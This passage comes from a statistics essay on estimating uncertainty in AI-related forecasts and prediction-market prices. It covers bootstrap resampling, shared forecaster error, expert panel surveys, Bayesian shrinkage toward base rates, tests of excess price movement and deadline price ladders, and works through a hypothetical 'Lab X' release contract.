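One draw might contain the 75% forecast twice and leave out the 5% and 25% forecasts, for a mean of 35%. About a third of draws leave out the 75% forecast, and their means average 26%. The 95% interval for Lab X runs from about 20% to 41%.

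A textbook formula gives nearly the same standard error as the bootstrap. Dividing the forecasts' standard deviation of 19.7 points by √12 gives a standard error of 5.7 points for the mean, while the bootstrap gives 5.4. The bootstrap figure is lower because a small sample tends to be a little less spread out than the pool it came from. The shortfall is 4% with twelve forecasts and 11% with five. A Student's *t* interval, which corrects for the small sample, runs from 18% to 42%. The bootstrap also works for numbers whose standard error has no simple formula, which can include a market price.

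*Reconstruction* (2026) cites textbook guidance of about 1,000 bootstrap draws for an interval of this kind and notes that many analyses use about 2,000. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019), an early survey of AI researchers, used 10,000. Extra draws make the ends of the interval more stable, but they add no information beyond the opinions already in the pool.

### Mean, median or log-odds

The mean is only one way to combine forecasts. The same draws give an interval for any other:

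| Way of combining | Lab X forecast | 95% bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 30% | 20% to 41% |
| Median | 27.5% | 17.5% to 37.5% |
| Mean of the log-odds | 27% | 17% to 39% |

The three differ most in how they treat extreme forecasts. If the person at 5% had said 0.5%, the mean would fall by less than half a point and the median would not move, but the log-odds version would drop from 27% to 23%. Adamczewski (2024) argues in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that this sensitivity helps only if the extreme forecasts should be taken at face value. A single forecast of 0% would pull the log-odds average to zero, and many of the AI researchers in the survey Adamczewski studied answered 0% or 100%.

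The median protects against careless answers. *ForecastBench* (2024) describes a survey in which 500 members of the public and 39 superforecasters each answered 20 questions from a list of 200. *AIA Forecaster* compares ways of combining those answers. The public's median had a Brier score of 0.145, against 0.159 for its mean. Using the median or the mean made little difference for the superforecasters, whose scores were 0.111 and 0.112. On Lab X, the choice moves the forecast by three points at most, which is small compared with an interval 20 points wide.

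### When forecasters share a mistake

The bootstrap interval would be exactly as wide if all twelve people had overestimated the chance by ten points. The forecasts would run from 15% to 85% with a mean of 40%, but the differences between people, which are all that resampling measures, would be the same.

To allow for shared error, suppose that a fraction ρ of the variance of each forecaster's error is common to all of them. This fraction is the error correlation. If *s*² is the variance of the forecasts and *n* the number of forecasters, the variance of the mean is

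*s*²/(1 − ρ) × (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)/*n*

With ρ = 0.3, the Lab X numbers work out like this:

- The forecasts have a variance of 386. That reflects only the errors that differ between people, which are 70% of the total, so the total is 386/0.7 = 552.
- The shared part is 30% of 552, or 166. Averaging does nothing to it.
- The individual part is 386, and averaging over twelve people cuts it to 32.
- The two add up to 198, so the standard error is √198, or about 14 points.

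That is two and a half times the 5.7 points that the simple formula gives. The 95% interval would run from 2% to 58%, or from 8% to 62% if one does the sums in log-odds, which suit low probabilities better. A larger crowd hardly helps:

| Error correlation | Standard error, 12 forecasters | Standard error, 300 forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.7 points | 1.1 points |
| 0.1 | 8.7 points | 6.6 points |
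| 0.3 | 14.1 points | 12.9 points |
| 0.5 | 20.5 points | 19.7 points |

The value of 0.3 for ρ is an assumption. The forecasts on a single question aren't enough to estimate ρ, because they don't reveal the error they share. Estimating it requires comparing forecasts with outcomes across many resolved questions, and the record on AI questions is short.

The limited record suggests that ρ is well above zero. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a tournament on long-term risks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that 38 of the tournament's questions had resolved by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated how well language models would score on three AI benchmarks, and that the superforecasters missed by more. In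 a spring 2026 survey, the institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. A model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes on 8 May, before the survey had closed.

The shared error can go in either direction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes forecasts for 2025 that overshot. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast on that year's questions was about right on benchmarks, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how much the public would care about AI. A reader therefore can't remove the error by shifting the forecast, and has to widen the interval instead. The Bayesian methods in the next section do that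 more formally.

### What 277 experts expected

Large expert panels produce very narrow bootstrap intervals. In August and September 2025, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), run by the Forecasting Research Institute, asked for the chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem or substantially help to solve one. According to LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), 277 experts answered. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, report the medians and quartiles:

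| By the end of | Median expert | Middle half of experts | Approximate 95% interval for the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 20% | 10% to 50% | 18% to 27% |
| 2040 | 60% | 30% to 81% | 53% to 65% |

The last column is my estimate. With 277 people, the median of a new sample falls between the 44th and 56th percentiles of the pool 95% of the time. I assumed that answers were spread evenly between the published quartiles.

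In November 2026, Claude and Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis. The median expert had given a 10% chance of such a result by 2027. That alone doesn't show the panel was wrong, since events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten. For 2030, the result is twice as likely under a 40% forecast as under a 20% forecast, which is a moderate reason to shift some trust from the median expert to the bolder ones.

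The question has not formally resolved, either. Under the rules in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a solution counts only once the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts it, at least two years after publication. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (4 December 2026) defends the institute's "unhurried" evaluation. A proof published in late 2026 or after can't meet the two-year condition by the end of 2027. The panel's 10% for 2027 was therefore far too high for the question as written, but it looks low for the question as most readers would understand it.

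Panelists disagreed about what they were forecasting. Many low forecasters cited the two-year rule, while high forecasters mostly wrote about AI's progress in mathematics. If half a panel thinks the chance of a proof is 20% and the other half thinks the chance of an accepted prize claim is zero, their mean of 10% estimates neither probability, but resampling the panel would still put a tight interval around it.

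Experts also worked from much the same facts. The median forecast for 2030 was 20.5% among superforecasters and 20.4% among experts. The 17 forecasters on the similar Metaculus question described earlier gave about 27%. LEAP had sixteen times as many forecasters but got a similar answer, as one would expect if what everybody knew limited the forecasts, rather than how many people answered. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster who also works on LEAP, gave 40%. He was influenced most by an early 2025 statement from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that a solution might be a year and a half away. Mayland had expected other panelists to give the statement more weight, and suggested that some had never seen it.

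Question wording can shift a whole panel's forecasts. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers estimated when machines would outperform people at every task and when they could do every occupation. These dates should be nearly the same, but the reported medians were 2047 and 2116. Resampling the answers to one version of the question would not reveal this 69-year gap.

For this kind of survey, Adamczewski dropped the bootstrap interval and showed the range covering the middle half of answers. The median expert gave a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, and the middle half of answers ran from 1% to 60%. That range describes how much experts disagree, but it can also serve as a rough error bar. In the formula above, a large panel's shared error is as big as the spread of its answers when ρ is 0.5, so reading the spread as the panel's error in effect assumes that half of the error variance is shared.

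### How many forecasters are enough

If shared error dominates, accuracy should improve quickly over the first few forecasters and then level off. In Rethink Priorities' *How does forecast quantity impact forecast quality on Metaculus?*, Charles Dillon tested this on 626 yes-or-no questions that resolved within a year. Dillon took the crowd's forecast a quarter of the way through each question's life and compared its Brier score with the number of forecasters.

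Each doubling in the number of forecasters was associated with a Brier score 0.012 lower (95% interval, 0.026 lower to 0.002 higher). The average score was 0.196 for questions with two to seven forecasters and 0.133 for those with 91 to 127. Dillon concluded that ten forecasters deserve about as much trust as thirty.

Popular questions may be easier, so Dillon also followed individual questions as they gained forecasters. Among the 163 questions that ended up with 32 to 90 forecasters, the average score was 0.236 with two forecasters, 0.197 with eight and 0.179 with 32. However, later forecasters may have seen news that earlier ones had not.

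Averaging explains little of the improvement in either comparison. If forecasters' errors are independent, they add *s*²/*n* to the expected Brier score. For a crowd with the same spread as the Lab X crowd, going from 8 people to 128 would lower the score by about 0.005, whereas Dillon's slope implies 0.048. Most of that difference, if it is real, must come from easier questions, later information or newcomers who know something the others don't. For Lab X, replacing the twelve forecasters with an unlimited number from the same pool would lower the expected score by only 0.003, while removing a shared error with ρ = 0.3 would lower it by 0.017.

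Dillon's data also offer a check on the bootstrap itself. When new forecasters are random draws from the same pool, the size of the move in the crowd's forecast should fall by a factor of √2 with each doubling:

| Crowd grows from | Average move observed | Move expected from random draws |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 11.6 points | 11.6 points (starting value) |
| 4 to 8 | 9.4 points | 8.2 points |
| 8 to 16 | 7.2 points | 5.8 points |
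| 16 to 32 | 7.4 points | 4.1 points |

By the last row, the forecast moved almost twice as much as random draws would explain. A bootstrap of the first 16 forecasters would have underestimated how far the next 16 moved the forecast. Dillon found little sign that later forecasters copied earlier ones, since the middle half of forecasts stayed about 21 points wide as crowds grew.

Another way to hold difficulty constant is to resample individual forecasts within popular questions, which Dillon suggested as a next step. A researcher takes a question with 200 forecasters, scores the median of five drawn at random, repeats this thousands of times, and then does the same with draws of ten, twenty and fifty. A draw of five often misses the latest forecasts, though, so small crowds look worse partly because their information is older.

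A small group of skilled forecasters can do better than a larger, less skilled one. In the survey behind *ForecastBench*, each question had an average of eight superforecasters and, by my arithmetic, about fifty members of the public. The superforecasters' median scored 0.111 and the public's 0.145, where lower is better. But the superforecasters had nine days to the public's one hour, and halfway through they could read one another's reasoning. Forecasts move closer together after people talk, so the bootstrap interval narrows whether or not the group has learned anything.

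### Resampling traders

A bootstrap for a market should resample traders, because a different set of traders might have turned up. Resampling prices or trades makes little sense, since a market price isn't an average of forecasts. The method below is a proposal that no published work has tested.

If the earlier twelve-trader market runs on the logarithmic formula with *b* set to 100, and the traders' beliefs are the twelve forecasts above, the price settles at 28%. The trader whose forecast is 75% ends up with 203 Yes shares, and the trader whose forecast is 5% ends up with 201 No shares.

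Drawing twelve traders with replacement and adding up their shares gives a 95% interval from below 1% to above 99%, which is too wide to be useful. A second copy of the most optimistic trader adds 203 Yes shares and lifts the price from 28% to 75%. In a real market, the second optimist would see a higher price and buy less.

Resampling beliefs instead of shares allows for that:

1. Estimate each trader's belief and appetite for risk from their bets.
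2. Draw twelve traders with replacement, each keeping both.
3. Calculate the price at which this group would settle against the formula.
4. Repeat several thousand times and take the middle 95% of prices.

For Lab X, the result is 19% to 40%, close to the interval for the log-odds mean. The first step is weak because a holding of 203 Yes shares could belong to a bold trader who puts the probability at 75% or a cautious one who is nearly certain. The method also assumes that everyone trades until the price settles, which often doesn't happen in a thin market.

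A cruder version needs no estimate of beliefs. The computer replays each drawn trader's bets in random order, but a copy buys only at prices no worse than the worst the original paid. This keeps a second copy of an optimist from pushing the price to absurd levels. The rule probably understates the prices traders would accept, since someone who stopped buying at 36 cents may have been willing to pay 45.

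Dropping one trader at a time is simpler still. Without the 75% trader, the other eleven would settle on a price of 25%. Without the 5% trader, the price would be 32%. No single trader moves the price much here because all twelve have the same appetite for risk. If the 75% trader had ten times the appetite for risk, the price would be 47%, and removing that trader would lower it to 25%. A range from dropping traders has no confidence level, but it quickly shows whether the price mostly reflects one trader's opinion.

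The same test works on an order book. In the earlier Lab X book, removing the 250-contract bid at 24 cents leaves a best bid of 20 and lowers the midpoint from 30 to 28. Removing the offer at 36 instead raises the midpoint to 33. All of this requires knowing who placed each order or trade. Polymarket's records identify traders by their cryptocurrency wallets, but the Kalshi records that Le used list only the price, size and time of each trade, not the account behind it.

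All of these intervals cover only the sampling error in the market's price.

### Resampling past events

The bootstrap can also put an interval around a calibration curve, which shows how often contracts at each price resolve Yes. Here it should resample events rather than individual contracts or trades, because a single surprise can decide many contracts on the same event. An election with twenty contracts and 100,000 trades is therefore resampled as one unit.

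Of the 40 contracts priced at 30 cents, 12 resolved Yes. If all 40 are independent, the bootstrap interval for the frequency of Yes runs from 18% to 45%. Suppose instead that they came from ten events with four contracts each, and the four always resolved the same way, so three events resolved Yes and seven No. Resampling the ten events with replacement then gives an interval from 0% to 60%. Real contracts usually fall somewhere between these two cases.

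Le measured the difference for the gap in the slope *b* between large and single-contract trades in Kalshi's political markets. Averaged over the different times left to resolution, the gap was 0.53, and its 95% interval depended on what Le resampled:

| Unit drawn | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|
| Trades | 0.29 to 0.75 |
| Contracts | 0.14 to 1.32 |
| Events | 0.12 to 1.80 |

Resampling events gives an interval almost four times as wide as resampling trades. For the individual slopes, standard errors that accounted for trades belonging to the same event were about 50 times as large as those that treated every trade as independent. On Polymarket, the corresponding gap looked real when Le resampled trades, but resampling contracts gave an interval of −0.31 to 1.12, which includes zero.

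Price histories have the same problem. Thirty daily prices of Lab X count as one result because they all share one outcome. *Split the Labor* (2026) applies this rule to a forecasting test with many snapshots of each case, resampling whole cases so that related snapshots stay together.

Resampling also reproduces the dataset's mix of questions. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) uses bootstrap intervals to score AI forecasters on prediction-market events, most of which are sports events, and repeats the analysis with fewer sports events to see whether the results change. An interval computed from mostly sports events describes how well prices predict sports outcomes, however many events the dataset contains.

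For AI questions, even the platform's own grouping into events may be too fine. The three Manifold questions that one Riemann proof satisfied were separate markets, but a bootstrap should resample them together. The same applies to questions on several labs' release dates if they all depend on the same supply of chips. Grouped this way, a few hundred resolved markets may amount to only a few dozen independent results, and the width of the interval should reflect that smaller number.

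## Bayesian intervals from prices, track records and price histories

The bootstrap intervals for Lab X used only twelve people's opinions. Bayesian methods also use outside evidence, such as how similar questions turned out. They start with a prior, the range of values that seem plausible before seeing a piece of evidence. Combining the prior with the evidence gives a posterior, the range that remains plausible afterwards. A 90% interval covers the middle 90% of the posterior.

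### The record of similar contracts

Suppose a reader finds 40 resolved AI contracts that traded near 30 cents with little money behind them, and 9 of them resolved Yes. The reader wants the underlying frequency, meaning the share that would resolve Yes if there were thousands of such contracts. A uniform prior treats every frequency from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. The posterior is then a beta distribution, and the arithmetic is only counting:

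- The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1).
- Each Yes adds 1 to the first number, and each No adds 1 to the second.
- After 9 Yes and 31 No, the posterior is Beta(10, 32). Its mean is 10/42 = 24%, and its 90% interval runs from about 14% to 35%.

This is a frequency interval. The 24% is also the chance that the next such contract resolves Yes, if the reader has no reason to think that contract differs from the other 40.

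The uniform prior has the same effect as one imaginary Yes and one imaginary No. A reader with more faith in prices could start from Beta(3, 7), which has a mean of 30% and counts as ten imaginary contracts. The posterior mean would still be 24%, and the interval would run from 15% to 34%. The choice of reference class matters much more, as these invented counts show:

| Reference class, all priced near 30¢ | Resolved Yes | Mean | 90% interval |
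|---|---|---|---|
| AI labs' release dates | 2 of 10 | 25% | 8% to 47% |
| Thinly traded AI questions | 9 of 40 | 24% | 14% to 35% |
| Thinly traded questions on any topic | 112 of 400 | 28% | 24% to 32% |

The release-date contracts most resemble the Lab X question, but ten are too few to estimate a frequency precisely. The broadest class gives the narrowest interval, but its frequency comes mostly from contracts on sport, weather and cryptocurrency.

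Related outcomes widen these intervals. If the 40 AI contracts depended on only 10 separate events, a rough correction is to divide both counts by four. The posterior then becomes Beta(3.25, 8.75), with a mean of 27% and an interval from 9% to 49%.

A hierarchical model avoids the choice between a small, relevant class and a large, less relevant one. It estimates a figure for each topic and pulls that figure towards the pattern across all topics, pulling harder when the topic has little data. Le built one for Kalshi, using 216 groups of trades sorted by topic, time left and trade size. Each group has an estimate of the slope *b* from Le's calibration formula, with a standard error. The model treats each topic's departure from the common pattern as a draw from a bell curve, whose width it estimates from the data. The slope for politics differed from the average by 0.156 in the raw figures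 and by 0.107 after the model allowed for noise. The model's 95% ranges covered 215 of the 216 observed slopes, about ten more than expected, so Le's standard errors may be slightly too large.

Kalshi has no AI category in Le's data, but the other topics can still help. For a 30-cent price with more than a month left, the six topics' figures given earlier average 24%, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. A reader who thinks AI is a topic like the others can combine the two sources:

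1. The 40 AI contracts give 22.5%, with a standard error of about 7 points.
2. The other topics give 24%, with a standard deviation of 5 points.
3. Weighting each by 1 over its variance puts 35% of the weight on the AI contracts and 65% on the other topics.
4. The result is 23%, with a 90% interval from 17% to 30%.

The ten release dates alone would get only 12% of the weight. The weights and the interval depend on the 5-point difference between topics, which comes from just six topics. If topics differed by 10 points, the AI contracts would get 69% of the weight and the interval would widen to between 14% and 32%. AI may also be unlike the other six topics. Le dropped markets with fewer than ten trades, so the record excludes the most thinly traded contracts.

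### Pulling a noisy price towards the base rate

Counting past contracts does not use the Lab X order book. Another method treats the 30-cent price as a noisy measurement of the price a deep, well-informed market would set, and the base rate as a prior for that price. Suppose 15% of past questions about whether an AI lab would release a named model within six months resolved Yes, whatever their price.

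The calculation uses log-odds, which keep the answer between 0% and 100%. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 around a 5-cent price covers about 3% to 8%, whereas ten points either way would go below zero. If the price has log-odds *L*₁ and noise *s*, and the base rate has log-odds *L*₀ and spread *t*, then:

estimate = (*L*₁/*s*² + *L*₀/*t*²) / (1/*s*² + 1/*t*²)

standard deviation = 1/√(1/*s*² + 1/*t*²)

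For Lab X:

1. The 30-cent price has log-odds of −0.85, and the noise is 0.5.
2. The 15% base rate has log-odds of −1.73. A spread of 0.8 means that about two-thirds of such questions deserve a probability between 7% and 28%.
3. The weights are 1/0.5² = 4 for the price and 1/0.8² = 1.56 for the base rate, so the price gets 72% of the total.
4. The weighted average is −1.10, which is a probability of 25%.
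5. The standard deviation is 0.42. The 90% interval runs from −1.79 to −0.40, or from about 14% to 40%.

The 25% is the median of the posterior. Its mean, the figure that matters for a single bet, is about 26%.

We can estimate the noise's standard deviation of 0.5 from the order book. In the earlier example, $500 could move the last price as low as 12% or as high as 50%, a range of 2 in log-odds. If the price would stay within that range about 95% of the time, the range covers about four standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 0.5. The $500 is a judgment about how much one enthusiast might stake, and a deeper book means less noise only if that amount stays the same.

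Adding up separate sources of noise gives a similar figure:

- **The spread.** If the right price could be anywhere between 24 and 36 cents, the standard deviation is 0.17.
- **Too few traders.** Twelve traders whose estimates have a standard deviation of 1 produce an average with an error of 1/√12 = 0.29.
- **Old hunches.** The leftovers of four careless five-point pushes came to about six points, or 0.29.

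The squares of independent errors add, so the total error is √(0.17² + 0.29² + 0.29²) = 0.44. This leaves out error that the traders share. If a quarter of the variance in their estimates is shared, the total rises to 0.65 and the estimate becomes 23%, with an interval from 12% to 41%.

The noise figure affects the lower end of the interval much more than the upper end:

| Noise in the price | Weight on the price | Estimate | 90% interval |
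|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 91% | 28% | 21% to 37% |
| 0.5 | 72% | 25% | 14% to 40% |
| 1 | 39% | 20% | 8% to 41% |

The choice of base rate matters about as much. If the base rate is 32%, the share of Manifold's AI markets that resolved Yes, the same calculation gives 31%, with an interval from 18% to 47%. A question about a launch date is probably more like past launch-date questions than like everything tagged "ai", but it is worth running the calculation with both base rates.

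The 24% from the 40 similar contracts would be the wrong base rate here. Those contracts were chosen because they traded near 30 cents, so the 24% already reflects the price. Combining the Beta(10, 32) posterior with the price again gives an interval from 17% to 36%, which is narrower than the original 14% to 35% even though there is no new evidence. The base rate has to come from questions that the reader chose without looking at their prices.

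Shrinkage can also do harm if traders have already allowed for the base rate. Careful traders who know that few such launches happen on time will pay 30 cents only if they have a good reason, and their price needs no correction. The risk is clearest at high prices. If Lab X traded at 80 cents, the same formula would cut it to 62%, but Le's figures suggest raising it, because long-dated prices on Kalshi tended to be too close to 50%. The slope for cryptocurrency contracts, for instance, would raise an 80-cent price to 87%. At 30 cents, both corrections lower the price.

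The evidence on very thin AI markets favors shrinkage, since new Manifold markets were overpriced on average and thinly traded ones were hardly more accurate than the base rate. For a contract with a few hundred active traders, Le's correction seems the safer starting point.

### How much a price should move

A price history provides evidence about noise that a single price does not, because noise moves a price back and forth with little net change. Measuring the noise requires a standard for how much the price should move without it.

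Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derived one that holds whatever the news turns out to be. They define movement as the sum of squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a forecaster who updates rationally, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty. The proof takes one line of algebra. If the probability goes from *p* to *q*, then:

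movement − fall in uncertainty = (*q* − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *q*(1 − *q*)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *q*)

A rational forecaster's best guess of tomorrow's probability *q* is today's *p*, so the right-hand side averages zero. A contract that starts at *p* and runs until the outcome is known should therefore have a total movement of *p*(1 − *p*) on average. For Lab X at 30%, that is 0.21. The delayed chip shipment from the first section shows how the total stays the same whichever way the news arrives:

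- **No news until the deadline.** The price jumps to 1 with a chance of 30% or to 0 with a chance of 70%. Average movement is 0.3 × 0.49 + 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.21.
- **News about the chips first.** The price goes to 50% or 10%, a movement of 0.04 either way. The final jump then adds 0.25 from 50% or an average of 0.09 from 10%, which is 0.17 over the two cases. The total is again 0.21.

Thin markets use up this allowance quickly. When customers trade at random at Lab X's bid or ask, as in the earlier example, each trade adds 0.5 × 0.12² = 0.0072 to the movement on average. After 29 trades, this bouncing alone adds up to about 0.21, even though nobody has learned anything about the release. Augenblick and Rabin give the general rule that noise with variance σ² adds 2σ² of movement per reading. Here σ is 6 cents, which gives the same 2 × 0.06² = 0.0072.

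A reader can run the rule backwards to estimate the noise. Suppose 30 daily changes in the Lab X midpoint have squares that add up to 0.12, and the price has ended where it began. Uncertainty hasn't fallen, so all 0.12 is excess movement:

1. The excess is 0.12/30 = 0.004 a day.
2. Half of that is the noise variance, 0.002, so the standard deviation is about 4.5 cents.
3. Near 30%, dividing by *p*(1 − *p*) = 0.21 converts this to log-odds, giving about 0.21.

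That figure could replace the spread's 0.17 in the sum above. It misses slow errors, such as a hunch that stays in the price for two months, because the rule assumes that the noise in each reading is unrelated to the noise in the one before. Thirty days of real news that cancelled out would also look the same as noise, so the estimate is only useful as an average over many similar contracts.

A single price history can rarely show that a market moves too much. Movement can't be negative and averages 0.21 for a rational history starting at 30%, so such a history has at most a 5% chance of exceeding 0.21/0.05 = 4.2. Augenblick and Rabin tighten this limit to about 2.5 for a contract like Lab X. Random bouncing would take roughly 340 trades to reach 2.5. For a test that pools many histories, they suggest a total movement of at least 3, or about 15 contracts that start at 30%. No test of this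 kind can show that a single price moves too little, so a stale price always passes.

In Augenblick and Rabin's data, 3,408 volunteers who forecast geopolitical events moved their probabilities 20% more than their gains in certainty justified. Random reporting errors would explain this only if a typical error were 13 points when the forecaster believed 50%, which the researchers considered implausible. The same people tended to move too much in both halves of the year, so the excess looks like a habit. Prices on the betting exchange Betfair during sports matches moved 4.6% too much, or 1.2% once the researchers dropped trades smaller than 1% of the average size. A price in a liquid market can thus be much steadier than the beliefs of the people trading in it, but tiny trades accounted for most of the remaining excess, and a thin contract may have only tiny trades.

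Besides noise, excess movement may come from traders overreacting to news or forgetting what they already knew when new information arrives. Too little movement suggests that they underreact or cling to their first opinion. Noise and miscalibration can also offset each other. If contracts at 30 cents resolve Yes only 24% of the time, the expected movement from a single final jump is 0.186, which is 0.024 below the allowance. Three or four random trades between bid and ask would add enough movement to hide the shortfall, so a market that passes the test may still be badly calibrated.

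Traders seem to overreact to weak news and underreact to strong news. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2024), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, asked 500 basketball fans to update a team's chance of winning after each shot. The fans gave first-quarter shots, which are weaker evidence, about 1.6 times the weight they deserved, and gave fourth-quarter shots less than two-thirds of the weight they deserved. The paper's explanation is that people can tell which way news points but are unsure how strong it is, so they treat all news as moderately strong. Betting prices for about 260,000 sports events and prices of options on the US stock market followed the same pattern, moving too much when the event's end or the option's expiry was far off and too little when it was close.

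The Lab X question has six months to run, and most news about it, such as an executive's hint in an interview, is weak evidence. If its traders behave like the others, the price will move too far on each hint. If a supplier confirms in June that the chips never came, the price should move a long way but will probably move too little.

### Inferring the outcome from prices and volumes

*Prediction Markets as Bayesian Inverse Problems* uses the price history more ambitiously, to infer whether the event will happen. The January 2026 paper needs only the price and the volume traded in each period. It works with changes in the log-odds of the price and assumes that one of three types of trader is behind each change:

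- **Informed traders** push the price towards the truth, and push harder when volume is high.
- **Noise traders** push it up or down at random.
- **Manipulators** push it away from the truth, but only when volume passes a threshold. Their random moves include occasional very large ones.

Volume also affects which type is likely to be at work. If *y* is the outcome (1 for Yes, 0 for No), the likelihood of a log-odds change Δ*x* at volume *v* is a weighted mixture:

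*f*_*y*(Δ*x* | *v*) = ρ₁(*v*) × informed_*y*(Δ*x*) + ρ₂(*v*) × noise(Δ*x*) + ρ₃(*v*) × manipulator_*y*(Δ*x*)

The weights ρ add up to 1. Multiplying these likelihoods over all periods gives the likelihood of the whole history under Yes and under No. Since nobody knows how strong or how common each type is, the model averages each likelihood over a prior for those quantities. The ratio of the two averages is the Bayes factor, and adding its logarithm to the prior log-odds gives the posterior log-odds. For example, if the Lab X history were twice as likely under Yes as under No, a prior of 30% would become 46%.

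In some markets, the outcome can't be inferred from the history, however long it is. If every active trader is a noise trader, or if manipulators exactly offset informed traders, Yes and No produce the same kind of history. If the model also allows "informed" traders to push the price the wrong way, a rising price fits a Yes with well-informed traders as well as it fits a No with misinformed ones. The paper rules out this last case by assumption. It also proves that the outcome is recoverable if there are enough periods in which informed traders are active and manipulators are not.

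That condition is hard to check in a market with twelve traders. If the price on Lab X rises from 30 to 40 cents, the buyer could be an employee who has seen the release schedule or a fan with $300, and the volume would be the same in either case.

The evidence for the model comes entirely from simulated histories, in four experiments:

| Experiment | Result |
|---|---|
| Lengthen the history from 10 to 500 periods | The error shrinks exponentially, at about the predicted rate |
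| Make informed traders rarer, with 100 periods | Accuracy drops sharply when their base weight falls below about 15% |
| Add random noise to the price changes | The Bayes factor shifts in proportion to the noise |
| Track the information gained over 600 periods | It rises quickly, then levels off as the outcome becomes clear |

The paper's outline mentions real market data, but the paper reports no results from it. The simulations use the same model to generate the histories and to interpret them, so they show that the method works when its assumptions are true.

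Even then, learning from the price history is slow. At average volume in the simulations, informed traders move the log-odds by about 0.05 per period, while the random changes have standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.5. Near 30%, that is about one cent of drift against six to ten cents of noise. By the paper's estimate, a reader gains about 0.015 in log-odds of evidence per period, so going from 50% to 95% sure of the right answer takes about 200 periods. After 30 periods, a reader who started at 30% would typically have reached only 40%, even if Lab X was going to release the model.

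The simulations are a weak test of manipulation because manipulators act only when volume exceeds 5, while the simulated volume averages 1 and passes 5 about once in 2,000 periods. In a thin market, by contrast, a few dollars move the price, so a manipulator needs hardly any volume.

The midpoint would be a better input to the model than Lab X's last-trade price. The model assumes that, given the outcome, price changes in different periods are independent. The last-trade price violates this assumption because a jump from 24 to 36 cents can only be followed by no change or a jump back. Each jump is also 0.58 in log-odds, which is larger than the simulated noise.

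The model's central assumption is that informed traders push the price steadily towards the true outcome, which suggests that somebody already knows the outcome or is learning it. This is plausible for an announcement that a lab has scheduled, but much less so for whether AI will reach some milestone in 2029, because the people best placed to know are still guessing. A long run of small price rises on such a question may only reflect optimism becoming more fashionable, but the model would count it as evidence for Yes.

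### Several deadlines at once

Exchanges often list several contracts on the same event with different deadlines. Each price limits the others, because a model released by March has also been released by June.

*Memoirs of an indifferent trader* (Berg, Geweke and Rietz, 2010) shows how to turn such a set of quotes into a full probability distribution. It uses data from the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small real-money exchange run by the University of Iowa, for the last 100 days before each US presidential election from 1992 to 2004. One contract paid in proportion to a candidate's share of the vote, and another paid $1 if the candidate won the most votes. Some years also had contracts on ranges, such as a share between 50% and 52%.

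Their method imagines a trader who, at the current quotes, has no wish to buy or sell anything. This trader's expected vote share must lie between the bid and ask of the first contract, and the trader's chance of a win must lie between the bid and ask of the second. Berg and colleagues then:

1. split the possible vote shares into 100 small steps and gave each an unknown probability;
2. turned every bid and ask into a limit on sums of those probabilities;
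3. chose, from all the distributions that respect the limits, the one that best fits a prior favoring smooth and concentrated shapes.

The third step has a large effect on the result because, with 100 unknown probabilities and between 4 and 12 limits, many distributions fit the quotes on any given day.

The usual shortcut is to assume a standard shape for the distribution, such as the bell curves one trader fitted to Kalshi's inflation contracts. Berg and colleagues found that on 62 of 399 days, the midpoints of the quotes did not fit any symmetric curve with a single central peak. Some of the distributions had two peaks. *The Shape of Macroeconomic Beliefs* similarly argues that Kalshi's inflation contracts would be of limited value to researchers if they gave only one more point forecast.

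A ladder for Lab X might look like this, with the June contract as before and the other quotes invented:

| Release by | Bid | Ask |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | 5¢ | 15¢ |
| 30 June | 24¢ | 36¢ |
| 30 September | 27¢ | 33¢ |
| 31 December | 40¢ | 58¢ |

The September ask is 33 cents, so the chance of a release by June can't be above 33% either. The ladder has cut the June range from 24–36% to 24–33% without anyone trading the June contract. It also limits the chance of a release in each quarter:

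| Quarter | Chance from the midpoints | Range the quotes allow | Smoothest fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to March | 10% | 5% to 15% | 13% |
| April to June | 20% | 9% to 28% | 11% |
| July to September | 0% | 0% to 9% | 9% |
| October to December | 19% | 7% to 31% | 9% |

The midpoints imply no chance of a release in the summer and a 19% chance in the autumn, which few traders can believe. The last column uses a simple version of the smoothness idea, picking the chances that change least from one quarter to the next. It puts the chance of a release by June at 24%, the lowest figure the quotes allow.

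That 24% reflects the preference for smoothness as much as it reflects the market. If a lab planned its launch around a May conference, the distribution of launch dates would have a sharp peak in the second quarter, and the smoothing would flatten it. Berg and colleagues' estimates were also often at the limits of what the quotes allowed. In 1996, their estimated chance of a Democratic win was at the upper limit on all 100 days. They also point out that their method returns a single best distribution with no measure of its uncertainty, though a longer computation could supply one. For Lab X, the range of 24% to 33% is more useful because it doesn't depend on the smoothing.

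The June 2026 price ladder for the next Millennium Prize award, which has an odd peak in 2028, illustrates the method. If each price could be off by five points, the ladder would also fit an 8% chance of an award in the rest of 2026 and a 10% chance in each of the next three years, with no peak. But 8% is hard to believe given how slowly the Clay Institute works, so some of the unevenness is probably real.

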